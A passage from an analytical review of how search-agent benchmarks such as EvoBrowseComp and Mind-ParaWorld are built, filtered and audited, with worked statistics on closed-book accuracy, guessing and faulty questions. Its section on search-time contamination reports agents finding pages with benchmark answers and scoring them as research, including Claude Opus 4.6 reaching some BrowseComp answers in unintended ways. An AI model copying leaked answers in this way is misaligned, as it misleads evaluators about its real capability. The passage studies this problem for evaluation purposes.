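EvoBrowseComp has 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese. Wang and colleagues count information as fresh if it became available on or after 1 January 2026. They first had DeepSeek-V3.2 search for people, organisations, products and events that had recently appeared in the news or on official sites. The search produced about 50,000 starting points across 50 subject areas. Three agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3.2, then built the questions.

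An invented example shows the steps. Suppose the starting point is a small museum that appointed a new director in 2026.

1. **Gathering facts.** The writing agent searches the web and opens pages about the museum. It finds the director's appointment and a new exhibition, both from 2026. It also finds older facts, including the name of a silversmith whose work the museum collects and the town where the silversmith was born. The agent's instructions require at least half of the facts to be fresh.
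2. **Filtering them.** A second agent looks for at least two independent sources for each fresh fact. It judges the older facts from memory alone and rejects them if they are too widely known. If fewer than five facts remain, the writing agent searches again.
3. **Writing the question.** The writing agent asks who took charge of the museum in 2026. It identifies the museum only through vague descriptions of the silversmith, the town and the exhibition. The last step must depend on a fresh fact.
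4. **Checking the reasoning.** A third agent turns the question into a graph, and a program looks for unnecessary clues and shortcuts. The agent then suggests how to make the next version harder.

Each node in the graph is a set of people, things or values, and three operations connect the nodes. Projection follows a relation, for instance from the Turing Award to its winners. Intersection keeps the members that two sets share, such as women who have won the Turing Award. Complement takes everything outside a set, such as people who have never won the award.

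A clue is redundant if nothing connects it to the rest of the graph. A shortcut is a path to the answer that bypasses the intended steps. Suppose the museum question also names the Oslo gallery that the new director previously ran. A solver could look up where that person went next without identifying the silversmith or the museum. The third agent would tell the writing agent to avoid this clue in the next version.

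The process runs for at least five rounds and ends when the graph has at least five connections and neither fault. DeepSeek-V3.2 then checks the wording, and six models with search tools answer the question three times each. Wang and colleagues discard the question if more than 80% of the 18 answers are identical and wrong, since this suggests that it has a second valid answer. They also discard it if all six models solve it.

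None of these steps tests the complete question closed-book. Such a test would take little effort compared with the searches, and the results suggest it would have removed some questions. The table shows closed-book accuracy for three models. The training dates for the Claude models come from Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*.

| Model | Date of model or training data | English | Chinese |
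|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Data to January 2026 | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Released December 2025 | 6.3% | 10.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Data to August 2025 | 6.0% | 8.8% |

Wang and colleagues say in their summary of the results that closed-book accuracy is below 11%, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored 14.0% in Chinese. They may have written the summary before they tested that model, when the highest score was DeepSeek-V3.2's 10.3%.

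Most other models scored below 5%. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.0% in English and 1.6% in Chinese, although *LiveBrowseComp* measured its closed-book pass@4 on BrowseComp-ZH at 62.0%. Asking about recent facts therefore greatly reduces the share of questions that models can answer from memory, but some models can still answer a noticeable share.

Claude Opus 4.8 may have learnt a few of the facts, because its training data extends into January 2026. But this cannot explain all the correct answers, because DeepSeek-V3.2 came out before any of the fresh facts became available and still answered 6.3% and 10.3% correctly. Claude Opus 4.6, whose training data ended in August 2025, reached about two-thirds of Opus 4.8's scores.

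Models may also guess the answer from older facts, which Wang and colleagues allow in each question because fresh ones are scarce. The answer must depend on a fresh fact, but it can still be a name the model already knows. In the museum example, a model might identify the museum from the silversmith and guess that its deputy director got the job. The graph would show no shortcut, because the model followed the intended path and guessed only the last step.

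The filter for widely known facts gives limited protection against this. Under its prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 gives the whole list of older facts a single label, which is "popular" only if most of them are widely known. One famous fact can therefore pass along with several obscure ones. The label also depends on DeepSeek-V3.2's knowledge, which may be narrower than another model's.

The writing agent might label a fact from a 2026 news article as fresh even though it was already public in 2025. The second agent checks whether a fresh fact is true, but its instructions don't include a search for earlier reports like the one *LiveBrowseComp*'s reviewers did.

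DeepSeek-V3.2 may have had a further advantage because it wrote the questions. It did much better closed-book than the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 0.8% in English and 3.5% in Chinese. When a model has to guess, it may favour the kinds of names it would choose when writing questions. Researchers could test this by having several models write questions and checking whether each does best on its own questions.

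Automation replaces most of the human labour and makes it practical to produce new questions regularly, but it leaves machine-written errors in the test. Two members of the research team checked 400 of the 800 questions against the facts that the agents had collected. All the facts were correct for 94.2% of these questions, and 90.8% of the questions were unambiguous and consistent with those facts. 87.8% passed every check. If the other questions are similar, about 98 of the 800 are faulty.

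The true number could be higher, because the reviewers worked from the collected facts and did not try to solve the questions from scratch. They could have missed a second valid answer elsewhere on the web. The automatic check for such answers is also weak, because it removes a question only if at least 15 of the 18 attempts give the same wrong answer, and the models' wrong answers to hard questions will often differ.

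For most of the models, the estimated share of faulty questions is larger than the share the model can answer from memory. Better checking of the questions might therefore improve EvoBrowseComp more than stricter rules about dates would.

### Mind-ParaWorld: invented facts

A model cannot have learnt a fact that someone made up after its training ended. Chen, Shen and colleagues used this idea to build Mind-ParaWorld, which has 1,608 scenarios about real people, teams and companies in an imagined future.

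The researchers collected names in 19 categories, such as footballers, singers and car brands, and formed 500 pairs of names from the same category. For each pair, a language model wrote four questions about events after the tested models' training data ended. A model then listed each question's "atomic facts", the researchers' term for the smallest pieces of information needed to answer it. The model gave each fact a value and worked out the answer.

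One question compares two footballers in the 2027–28 Premier League season. The solver must divide the number of fouls against Bruno Guimarães by his key passes, divide Rúben Dias's interceptions by the fouls he committed, and say which player has the higher ratio.

The agent cannot find these figures on the real web. Its search tool is another language model, which has the atomic facts and writes four short news items in response to each query. What the agent receives depends on how precise its query is:

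- A query about one attribute of one person or thing, such as the fouls against Guimarães that season, returns the figure if it is among the atomic facts.
- A precise query that matches none of the facts returns general background.
- A query that combines several things, such as a comparison of the two players, returns commentary and speculation without any of the facts.

In the published example, an agent made four precise queries and found that Guimarães had drawn 90 fouls and made 75 key passes, while Dias had made 27 interceptions and committed 15 fouls. The ratios are 1.20 for Guimarães and 1.80 for Dias, so the answer is Dias. The agent could not have got these figures by pasting the whole question into the search tool.

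The researchers then used Gemini 3 Pro to check the first 2,000 scenarios for contradictions and unrealistic facts. They also gave it all the facts for each question and had it answer three times, to see whether it reached the reference answer. These checks removed 392 scenarios, or 19.6%.

Chen, Shen and colleagues describe the facts as "provably unseen" during training. This is a stronger guarantee than a recent date can give, but models might still guess the answers. The Guimarães question has only two possible answers. So does a question about which club's signings played more minutes, among young players who moved between Manchester United and Borussia Dortmund. A model choosing at random would get such questions right half the time.

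The researchers did not report a separate closed-book test. The nearest substitute is the result for Youtu Agent 7B, a small model that almost never searched when given instructions on how to write queries. In one version of this test, it made about one search for every 50 questions and still answered 5.5% correctly, though larger models might guess correctly more often.

Other agents' results also suggest that they guessed. The researchers recorded the average share of facts each agent found on the hardest questions, which have at least 11 atomic facts. An agent that found 1.7% of the facts on average could have found all the facts for at most 1.7% of the questions. Subtracting 1.7 percentage points from its accuracy gives the minimum share of questions it answered correctly without finding all the facts.

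| Model | Average share of facts found | Accuracy | Correct without all the facts, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 1.7% | 10.7% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.2% | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.2% | 9.7% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5 | 8.4% | 22.1% | 13.7% |

Most of the correct answers in each row came without complete evidence. Not all of these were lucky guesses, because an agent may not need every fact. Some facts only confirm details such as a player's date of birth. Researchers could make lucky guesses less likely by asking for both ratios in the football question, not only the winner.

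Realistic facts also make guessing easier. Gemini 3 Pro checked that the facts were plausible, so the imagined future has to resemble the real world. A model with information about how Guimarães and Dias usually play may predict which ratio will be higher. Less realistic figures would be harder to predict, but an agent might then reasonably reject a correct search result.

This method needs little human labour, although a large language model has to answer every search during the test. Some questions may also be flawed. When the researchers gave models all the facts and asked only for the answer, the best model was right 91.0% of the time and the worst 67.2%. Some of the wrong answers are reasoning errors, but others may come from unclear questions or incorrect reference answers that the automatic checks missed.

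The simulated search results can be misleading. In the football example, several results give totals for the 2027–28 season but are dated August 2027, when the season would have only just begun. An agent that checked the dates would have good reason to distrust them.

In another example, the question was how accurately the basketball player De'Aaron Fox shot from close range against the New York Knicks, with and without Mitchell Robinson on the court. The benchmark had exact figures, but none of the agent's four queries matched them. According to some of the invented results, such detailed statistics were not public. The agent gave an estimate and got the question wrong. Given those results, it was reasonable to give up on the exact figures, though a more precise query might have found them.

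The search tool also works better with narrow queries. A real search engine can return a useful page for a query that names two players, but this tool withholds the facts. When the researchers told models to search for one attribute of one thing at a time, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 18.4% to 27.2%. Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent already trained to search the web, improved from 7.4% to 19.1%. Low scores may therefore be partly due to unfamiliarity with this tool's rules. Chen, Shen and colleagues consider the agents' failure to learn those rules from experience a weakness. That is a fair criticism of an agent that must work with unfamiliar tools, but it is less relevant to how well the agent searches the ordinary web.

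### When newer models catch up

Questions about recent facts can become answerable from memory as developers train new models on later data. Anthropic now lists June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. These models may have learnt many of the events from early 2026 that *LiveBrowseComp* and EvoBrowseComp treat as new. They may also have seen the *LiveBrowseComp* questions, which were published online. The scores below 2% from spring 2026 therefore do not show what these models can answer closed-book, and researchers would have to repeat the test to find out.

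Mind-ParaWorld's questions and answers have been public since March 2026, so a model trained on them could memorise the invented figures just as it could memorise real ones, even though the questions are set in an imagined future. Once the real 2027–28 football season is over, a model may also know the actual statistics for Guimarães and Dias. If these differ from the invented ones, a model that correctly remembers the real season could be marked wrong.

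## How to tell whether a filter worked

A closed-book filter can make two errors. It can keep a question that the backbone model can answer from memory, because the model happened to fail on that attempt or because the grading rejected a correct answer that was worded differently. An agent can then get part of its filtered score from memory. The filter can also remove a question that the model can't answer from memory, because the model guessed correctly. These removals make the test smaller and less representative.

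The number of questions removed does not show how often either error happened. A filter that removes 200 questions may have removed 200 that the model always answers from memory, or 200 that it happened to guess correctly among many it rarely gets right.

A researcher could measure both errors directly by planting questions whose status is clear. Moharir and colleagues tested their validation programs in a similar way, inserting faults such as out-of-order events into the case data, and the programs caught every one. To test a closed-book filter, a researcher might plant 50 questions about famous facts and 50 about invented ones. The share of famous-fact questions that survive estimates the first error, and the share of invented-fact questions that the filter removes estimates the second. The invented questions need the same format as the real benchmark questions, so that they are equally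 easy to guess. Both estimates would probably be too low, because real benchmark questions are less clear-cut than planted ones.

### Retesting with fresh attempts

A simpler check is to ask the surviving questions again, closed-book, and score the new attempts. A single-attempt filter removes every question the filter model answered correctly, so that model's original attempts always score zero on the remaining questions. That zero is therefore not evidence that the filter worked.

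Suppose a model answers 200 of 1,000 questions correctly closed-book, and the researcher removes those 200. The table shows what a second attempt would produce on average in three cases that all start from this 20% accuracy.

| The model's chance of success | Second attempt on the 800 kept | Second attempt on the 200 removed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on every question | 160 right (20%) | 40 right (20%) |
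| 40% on half the questions, none on the rest | 120 right (15%) | 80 right (40%) |
| Certain on 200 questions, none on the rest | 0 right (0%) | 200 right (100%) |

In the middle row, the filter removes 200 of the 500 questions that the model has some chance of answering. It keeps the other 300, along with the 500 that the model can't answer. On a second attempt, the model gets 40% of the 300 right, which is 120 of the 800 questions kept.

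The filter in the top row only discarded 200 questions at random, while the one in the bottom row worked perfectly. Closed-book accuracy on the full set does not distinguish the two filters, but a second attempt does.

A short formula covers all three rows. Let *m* be the model's average chance of success and *v* the variance of that chance from question to question. A question with chance *p* survives with probability 1 − *p*, so the average over the survivors gives less weight to the questions the model is likely to know. The expected accuracy on a second attempt is

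*m* − *v* / (1 − *m*) on the kept questions, and *m* + *v* / *m* on the removed ones.

In the table, *m* is always 0.2, and *v* is 0, 0.04 or 0.16. A single-attempt filter therefore works only to the extent that the model's chance of answering correctly differs between questions.

The retest also indicates whether more rounds of filtering are worth running. In the middle row, removing the 120 new successes would lower the expected accuracy on the next attempt to 10.6%, and another round would lower it to 7.1%. In the top row, the expected accuracy would stay at 20% no matter how many rounds the researcher ran.

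Researchers rarely retest the model on the questions they removed, although this is the easiest way to estimate the second error, removing too many questions. If the model answers only 40% of the removed questions correctly when asked again, it could not reliably answer most of them. The retest does not distinguish lucky guesses from facts the model recalls only sometimes, but in both cases a researcher who wanted to remove only what the model reliably knows has removed too much.

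The retest must give the model a chance to answer differently. Rerunning the model at temperature zero, the setting Moharir and colleagues used, would make the filter look better than it was. A researcher can raise the temperature, reword the questions or shuffle the options. Shuffling also shows whether the model got some questions right only because it tends to pick a particular letter.

A retest is less informative when the benchmark is small. With 800 questions, the standard error of a 20% result is 1.4 percentage points, small enough to distinguish the top two rows of the table. With 100 questions, it is 4 points, and those rows would be hard to tell apart.

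### Models that took no part in filtering

Retesting the model used as the filter shows little about what other models can answer from memory. For example, Moharir and colleagues report a closed-book floor of 5.7% on the 1,414 questions that survived the filter for RECON, their benchmark of fictional case files, and they describe this figure as biased downward by construction.

The bias arises because the floor comes from the same three models used for filtering. Each of the 190 removed questions had at least two correct responses, so the filter removed at least 380 correct responses, or about 127 per model. Those responses alone would have given the models an average accuracy of 7.9% on the original 1,604 questions. The filter would also remove some questions that a fourth model could answer, since models often guess alike, but it did not use that model's answers to choose which questions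 to remove. A fourth model might therefore score well above 5.7%.

Since the cases are fictional, the 5.7% measures guessing, not memory. Although instructed to abstain when unsure, the models did so on only 14.6% to 20.1% of the surviving questions. A model that never abstained might guess a few more answers correctly.

An outside test can change the picture considerably, as GPT-5's 34.7% on the filtered multiple-choice questions of Panigrahi and colleagues did.

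Six models with search tools screened the questions in EvoBrowseComp. When tested without tools on the English questions, five of them scored below 3% and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 6.3%. Claude Opus 4.8, which took no part in the screening, had the highest score without tools, 9.0%. Its broader knowledge may explain this better than its absence from the screening, particularly because the screening allowed search. Either way, testing only the six screening models would have underestimated how much a strong model could answer from memory.

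The most informative outside model is the one that the agent under test is built on. The next best choices are strong models from companies with no model on the panel.

An older model can also serve as a control. Qwen3-235B came out in 2025, before any of the fresh facts in EvoBrowseComp were available, but Wang and colleagues found that it answered 3.5% of the English questions and 7.0% of the Chinese ones without tools. A newer model's closed-book score is evidence of recent knowledge only if it clearly exceeds this kind of baseline, and even then the newer model may just be better at guessing.

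Outside tests need repeating as models improve. Wang and colleagues plan to rerun the closed-book test every year with that year's most advanced models and remove questions that most of them answer correctly. A question that only one of the models can answer will stay in the benchmark, which favours agents built on that model.

### Faulty questions among the survivors

Models may score poorly on every closed-book test of a question set because its reference answers are wrong. A filter tends to keep questions with wrong reference answers while it removes sound ones, so the share of faulty questions grows.

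A filter that removes only sound questions raises the share of faulty ones from *f* to *f* / (1 − *r*), where *r* is the share of all questions removed. If 50 of 1,000 questions are faulty, removing 400 sound ones raises the faulty share from 5% to 8.3% (50 of 600), and removing 800 raises it to 25% (50 of 200). In the second case, an agent that always found the true answer could score at most 75%.

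The filter can still remove some faulty questions. It may remove a question with two valid answers if the model happens to give the one that the benchmark accepts. It will also remove a question with a wrong reference answer if the model learnt that answer from seeing the benchmark in training.

Because filtering changes the share of faulty questions, researchers should audit the questions that remain. In Wang and colleagues' audit, two team members checked 400 finished questions, and 87.8% passed every check. The sampling error is only about two points either way, because the sample was half of the benchmark. All the answers followed from the facts the agents had collected, so the faults were in the facts or the wording. Nobody audited the discarded questions, so the result does not show whether filtering raised the share of faults.

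An audit's result depends heavily on what the reviewers see. The EvoBrowseComp reviewers worked from facts that the agents had already collected. Moharir and colleagues had three students judge each of 200 questions from extracts of the case file, without showing them the reference answers, and then compared the majority's answer with the reference.

The majority agreed with the reference answer on 173 questions, contradicted it on eight and was unsure on 19. That left 27 questions, or 13.5%, in doubt. Two more reviewers answered those questions from scratch, again without seeing the reference answers, and a third settled their disagreements. They found no wrong reference answers. Seven questions were ambiguous, and the researchers reworded them before testing any models.

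The reviewers found no errors in 200 questions, which by the researchers' calculation puts the true error rate below about 1.9%. The filter removed only 11.8% of the questions, so it could have raised a 1.9% error rate to at most 2.2%. The reviewers read extracts containing only the evidence supporting the answer, about four entries per question, so they could not have noticed a contradiction elsewhere in the file. This limitation matters less here than it would on the open web, because a program generated the facts and worked out the answers from them.

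Few benchmarks have answers that a program can derive, and checking hundreds of questions by hand takes a lot of work. Reviewers can use the filter's records to decide where to start. If models from several companies give the same closed-book answer and it is marked wrong, the reference answer may be mistaken, or the question may have a second valid answer. The models may also share a misconception or an outdated fact, so a person still has to check the evidence before changing anything.

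### Difficulty for people

Removing questions that a model can answer from memory may also leave questions whose answers are harder to find by searching. Facts that models remember tend to appear on many web pages, so they are also easier to find. An agent's score could therefore fall after filtering even if the agent never relied on memory.

People can help separate the two effects because they remember far fewer of these facts than a model does. If they solve the kept and removed questions at about the same rate, the filter probably hasn't made the searching much harder.

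*LiveBrowseComp* made a similar comparison between its own recent questions and those of BrowseComp. Annotators who had not written any of the questions tried some from both sets. They could use web search but had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 31% of the *LiveBrowseComp* questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, and took similar amounts of time on both sets. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that its questions are about as hard to answer by searching as BrowseComp's, and that models score lower on them because they can no longer rely on memory.

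Using the same people for both sets strengthens the design, but the near-equal rates are less precise than they look. *LiveBrowseComp* does not state how many people took part or how many questions they tried. If they tried 100 from each set, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points. The result makes a very large difference in difficulty unlikely, but it can't rule out a gap of several points.

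The makers also worked towards this match when they screened the questions. They dropped every question that people solved within 30 minutes, and the 31% is the solve rate on the questions that remained.

About 70% of the questions in each set went unsolved, and we learn little about them from the comparison. Some may have been very difficult, and others may have had wrong reference answers or depended on pages that have since disappeared. Two sets could have the same solve rate but very different numbers of impossible questions.

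Questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for agents. A person may give up on checking 80 small film companies, while an agent can work through the list. But a person can switch search engines when one hasn't indexed a page, while an agent may have only one.

Wang and colleagues also tested people on EvoBrowseComp. Six evaluators with postgraduate degrees each tried 100 questions, with a two-hour limit and no help from AI. They solved 24% of the English questions and 20% of the Chinese ones. Both rates are below the 30% that people solved on BrowseComp in the other study, which suggests that EvoBrowseComp answers may be harder to find by searching. But different people took the two tests, under different rules.

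To test a filter this way, a researcher would give the same people a random mixture of kept and removed questions without telling them which were which. If people solve about 30% overall, reliably detecting a difference of ten percentage points would take about 330 questions from each group. That is roughly 1,000 hours of work if people give up on a question after two hours. Counting how many web pages support each answer would take less work, but it measures how widely a fact appears, not how hard it is to find from the clues.

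### Search-time contamination

Some questions that a model fails in every closed-book test still do not measure search, because the agent can find the benchmark's own answer online. This problem is called search-time contamination. The filter correctly keeps these questions, since the model cannot answer them from memory. Once the agent has its tools back, it finds a page that reproduces the question with its answer, and the copied answer is scored as successful research.

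*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) measured how often this happened on six sets of medical questions. These questions are a severe test because exam-preparation sites, question banks and forums copy them widely. The main experiments used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent whose searches, opened pages and reasoning the researchers could inspect.

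They looked for three kinds of leak:

- **Benchmark metadata.** The search results include a link to a site likely to host the benchmark, such as Hugging Face, GitHub or an exam-preparation site. A program detects these by matching patterns in web addresses.
- **Question context.** An opened page contains the question's wording, or closely related text, but not the answer. A program finds the longest run of text that the page shares with the question and divides its length by the length of the question.
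- **Explicit answer.** An opened page contains both the question and the answer. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, decides whether it does.

The researchers compared the judge's decisions with human labels on Medbullets, one of the six sets. The judge found 83.3% of the pages that contained answers and flagged no others. Because it missed some pages, the counts below may be slightly too low. On MedQA, which draws on US medical licensing exams, people confirmed about 95% of the cases the judge flagged.

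| Benchmark | Questions | Agent opened a page with the answer | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 15.4% | 24.8% |
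| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 28.5% | 40.6% |

MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, was by far the worst affected. The agent got about 95% of the 507 exposed questions right. Leaving them out lowers the agent's score from 87.3% to about 85%.

The effect on the gain from search may be larger. If the model could answer the exposed questions from memory at the same rate as the whole set, it would have answered about 367 of them correctly without search. The agent answered 481 correctly with search. The extra 114 account for about 5 of the 15 points the agent gained from search, though it might have found some of those answers on other pages, without using the exposed ones.

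Links alone are a poor sign of cheating. On MedXpertQA, benchmark-related links appeared during 41% of the questions, but the agent opened a page with the answer on fewer than 1%. In an earlier study, Ziwen Han and colleagues (2025) looked for leaks by matching links to Hugging Face. This method can flag dataset pages that don't show the answers, and it misses forum posts that contain them.

Wang and colleagues also tracked the agent's current answer at each step. On MedMCQA, it was right 19% of the time just before a page exposed the answer and 79% just after. Part of this jump is an artefact of counting steps with no stated answer as wrong. The jump is still much larger than for the other kinds of leak. On most of the six sets, the agent progressed more slowly towards a correct answer after finding a benchmark-related link. Some websites listed the options in a different order, which at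 first led the agent to the wrong choice, but it often corrected itself a step or two later.

The headline estimate is that contamination inflated scores on the 149-question subset of Humanity's Last Exam by up to 4 points. This matches the difference between the agent's full score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on the 77 questions with no sign of a leak. But the agent saw the answers to only three questions, and removing those lowers its score by 1.5 points, to 23.3%. The rest of the difference comes from questions where only benchmark-related links or question text appeared, and those questions may have been easier. With only 77 questions, a 4-point difference could also be due to chance.

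Commercial agents have the same problem, though their search logs are mostly hidden. The researchers compared the first 100 MedQA questions with the pages each agent had visited and checked the matches by hand. Gemini Deep Research had visited a page containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the 100 questions, and Step Deep Research had done so for nine.

Valyu Deep Research had visited none, perhaps because it appears to search selected sources such as the medical database PubMed. Its rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. That figure is harder to interpret because a good researcher should find the article behind a medical question. Finding it counts as contamination only if the benchmark is meant to test reasoning rather than searching.

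Leaks on 60% of the questions seem to have made little difference to Gemini's score, which was 99% with search and 97% without. The model could already answer almost all the questions without search, so leaks could add little. A closed-book filter removes the questions a model can answer from memory, which are exactly the ones where a leak doesn't change its score.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the agent's backbone model can answer 600 of them from memory, and the answers to one question in ten are online. The agent gets those 600 right, solves 30% of the others through research without using leaked answers, and gets every leaked question right. Leaks raise its score from 72% to 74.8% on the full set, and from 30% to 37% on the 400 questions left after a perfect filter. Because the same leaks inflate the filtered score by more than twice as many percentage points, checking the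 agent's search logs is even more important after filtering.

The problem extends beyond medical questions. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached some BrowseComp answers in unintended ways. Correcting for 11 such cases lowered one of its scores from 86.81% to 86.57%.

New benchmarks are vulnerable too, because a search agent can find a question on the day it appears online. The questions in *LiveBrowseComp* and *EvoBrowseComp* are on Hugging Face, and an annual closed-book test would not show whether agents were finding them there.

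Wang and colleagues recommend giving all agents the same closed collection of sources, publishing full search logs and restricting access to benchmark files. BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection, so it no longer tests an agent on the live web. When agents search the live web, blocking the sites that host datasets helps, but the medical questions had spread to many other sites. A researcher can also search the logs for long passages that match the question, read the pages they came from, and rerun the affected questions with those pages blocked. Rerunning is fairer than marking the answers wrong, because the agent might have found the answer without the leak.

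## How filtering changes scores, gains and rankings

Removing the questions a backbone can answer from memory usually lowers an agent's score and raises its measured gain from search. Both changes follow from the earlier formula for accuracy on the full set:

*A* = *c* · *a*<sub>K</sub> + (1 − *c*) · *a*<sub>U</sub>

Suppose a backbone model can answer 40% of the questions correctly from memory (*c* = 0.4). With tools, the agent gets 95% of those right (*a*<sub>K</sub> = 0.95) and half of the others (*a*<sub>U</sub> = 0.5). It scores 68% on the full set, a raw gain of 28 points over the backbone's closed-book score. After a perfect filter, the agent scores 50% and the backbone's closed-book score is zero, so the gain is 50 points.

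The agent is the same in both cases, but its score falls by *c* · (*a*<sub>K</sub> − *a*<sub>U</sub>), which is 18 points here, and its gain rises by *c* · (1 − *a*<sub>K</sub> + *a*<sub>U</sub>), which is 22 points. The score would rise if the agent did worse on known questions than on unknown ones, which is unusual. The second expression can't be negative, so a filter of this kind never lowers the measured gain.

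Tao, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *MMSearch-Plus*, tested models on 311 questions about images, then looked separately at the 239 that no model had answered correctly without search. On the full set, OpenAI's o3 scored 15.1% without search and 37.0% with a text search tool, a gain of 21.9 points. On the 239 questions, it scored 31.4% with the tool and zero without it, because every question it had answered correctly without search had been removed. Filtering therefore lowered o3's score with the tool by 5.6 points and raised its gain from the tool by 9.5 points.

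These percentages correspond to 115 correct answers out of 311 and 75 out of 239, so o3 with text search solved 40 of the 72 questions the filter removed. That is 56%, compared with 95% in the invented example. Another model had answered some of the 72 without search when o3 had not.

Other kinds of filter have similar effects. In image search, for example, *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?* (2026) found that removing queries that could be solved with a shortcut lowered scores and raised the measured benefit of combining a picture with text.

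### Gains that search did not produce

Part of the larger gain from search after filtering can be an artefact. Suppose search doesn't help, and a model has a 20% chance of answering each question correctly with or without it. If the filter removes every question the model answers correctly in one closed-book attempt, its closed-book score on the remaining questions is zero. On a new attempt with search, it still scores about 20%, so search appears to add 20 points. Retesting the model closed-book on the remaining questions, and subtracting that score instead of zero, avoids this.

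Percentage increases exaggerate the change further. *HiFi-RAG* (2025) presents a system that answers questions from web pages. One of its tests uses questions about facts that became available after February 2025, and the system's Gemini models had a knowledge cutoff of January 2025. Search raised the score by 44.16% on these questions, compared with 16.3% on an ordinary validation set.

The 16.3% and 44.16% gains are both relative to the score without search. On the recent questions, search raised the score from 0.2022 to 0.2915, which is about nine points, or 44.16%. The same nine points would be a 16% increase for a system that started at 0.55. The difference between the two percentages could therefore come entirely from a lower starting score, with search adding no more points than before. On a second measure of answer quality, search raised the score on the recent questions by only 9.8%.

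### Comparing methods that share a backbone

Two agents built on the same backbone can answer the same questions from memory. Suppose the first is the agent in the first example, which gets 50% of the remaining questions right, and the second gets 60% of them right. If they do equally well on the questions they can answer from memory, the second agent scores 74% on the full set and leads by 6 points. On the filtered set, it leads by 10 points.

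If one agent solves 60 more questions than another both before and after a filter cuts a benchmark from 1,000 questions to 600, its lead grows from 6 to 10 percentage points, because the same 60 questions are divided by a smaller total. In general, removing a fraction *c* of the questions multiplies such a lead by 1 / (1 − *c*).

Results from Chou and colleagues allow a rough test of this. They reported accuracy on both filtered and unfiltered questions for six of the methods they ran with GPT-4.1-mini. Their own method, GDP-RAG, searches once, then plans further searches only for the information still missing. The table gives averages over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

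| Method | How it searches | Unfiltered | Filtered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP-RAG | Plans after a first search | 64.09% | 60.63% | −3.46 |
| PAR-RAG | Plans all the steps before searching | 62.87% | 58.20% | −4.67 |
| KnowTrace | Builds a graph of facts as it goes | 52.47% | 51.65% | −0.82 |
| Godbole and colleagues' method | Plans from an outline | 52.16% | 46.28% | −5.88 |
| IRCoT | Alternates reasoning and search | 50.25% | 44.56% | −5.69 |
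| Standard RAG | Searches once | 46.17% | 37.85% | −8.32 |

Every method scored lower on the filtered questions, but the ranking stayed the same. GDP-RAG's lead over standard RAG grew from 17.9 points on the full set to 22.8 on the filtered set. GPT-4.1-mini could answer about 28% of the questions from memory on average. If the two methods had scored equally on those questions, a 22.8-point lead on the filtered set would mean a lead of about 16.3 points on the full set. The reported 17.9 is slightly higher, perhaps because GDP-RAG also did better on the questions the model could answer from memory.

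Although some other gaps widened, PAR-RAG's lead over KnowTrace shrank from 10.4 to 6.6 points because KnowTrace's score hardly fell. Under the formula, KnowTrace therefore did about as well on unknown questions as on known ones. It may often have failed on questions that GPT-4.1-mini could answer from memory.

Differences between the two samples could also explain part of these results. Both have 600 questions from each set, so the filtered sample can't be the unfiltered one with the known questions taken out. Chou and colleagues balanced the filtered sample by difficulty, taking equal numbers of two-, three- and four-hop questions from MuSiQue, but they describe the other sample only as the "full unfiltered splits". GDP-RAG scored 54.5% on the filtered two-hop questions from MuSiQue and 35.8% on the four-hop ones. If the filtered sample had more four-hop questions than the unfiltered one,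 scores would have fallen even without a filter.

Chou and colleagues conclude from the unchanged ranking that filtering did not create GDP-RAG's lead. This is reasonable, but the comparison leaves out a seventh method, Search-o1. It scored 50.7% on the filtered questions, less than one percentage point behind KnowTrace, so it is the method most likely to have changed rank.

Other choices affected the ranking more than the filter did. When GPT-4.1-mini was replaced with the smaller GPT-4.1-nano on the filtered questions, PAR-RAG overtook GDP-RAG, 41.4% to 40.0%, and KnowTrace dropped from third place to fifth.

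The gap between methods also depended on the grading measure. The accuracy figures average exact match, word overlap, and whether the response contains the reference answer. With GPT-4.1-mini, GDP-RAG beat PAR-RAG by 5.7 points on exact match but by less than 0.1 on containing the reference answer, so PAR-RAG included the right answer about as often but in wording that matched the reference less closely.

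### When methods change places

When two methods use the same backbone model, filtering can reverse their ranking only if the method that does worse on unknown questions makes up for it on known ones. Tao and colleagues found such a reversal with o3. On all 311 questions, o3 did best when it could search for text and images and zoom in on marked regions of a picture, scoring 37.6% compared with 37.0% for text search alone. On the 239 questions left after filtering, it did best with text search alone.

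The researchers' split into easy and hard questions helps explain why. They labelled a question easy if o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered it without search or with image search only.

| o3's tools | Easy questions solved (of 94) | Hard questions solved (of 217) | Total (of 311) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | 47 | 68 | 115 |
| Text and image search, with zoom | 59 | 58 | 117 |

With the extra tools, o3 solved 12 more easy questions but 10 fewer hard ones than with text search. Any filter that removes mainly easy questions will therefore favour text search. But the extra tools led by only two questions on the full set, so the change in ranking is weak evidence that either set of tools is better overall.

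Adding tools could also make o3's answers worse. With text and image search but no zoom, it failed 23 easy questions that it had answered correctly from a fixed set of image search results. Tao and colleagues read ten of these runs and found that in nine, o3 never searched for the image and relied on text searches or its own knowledge.

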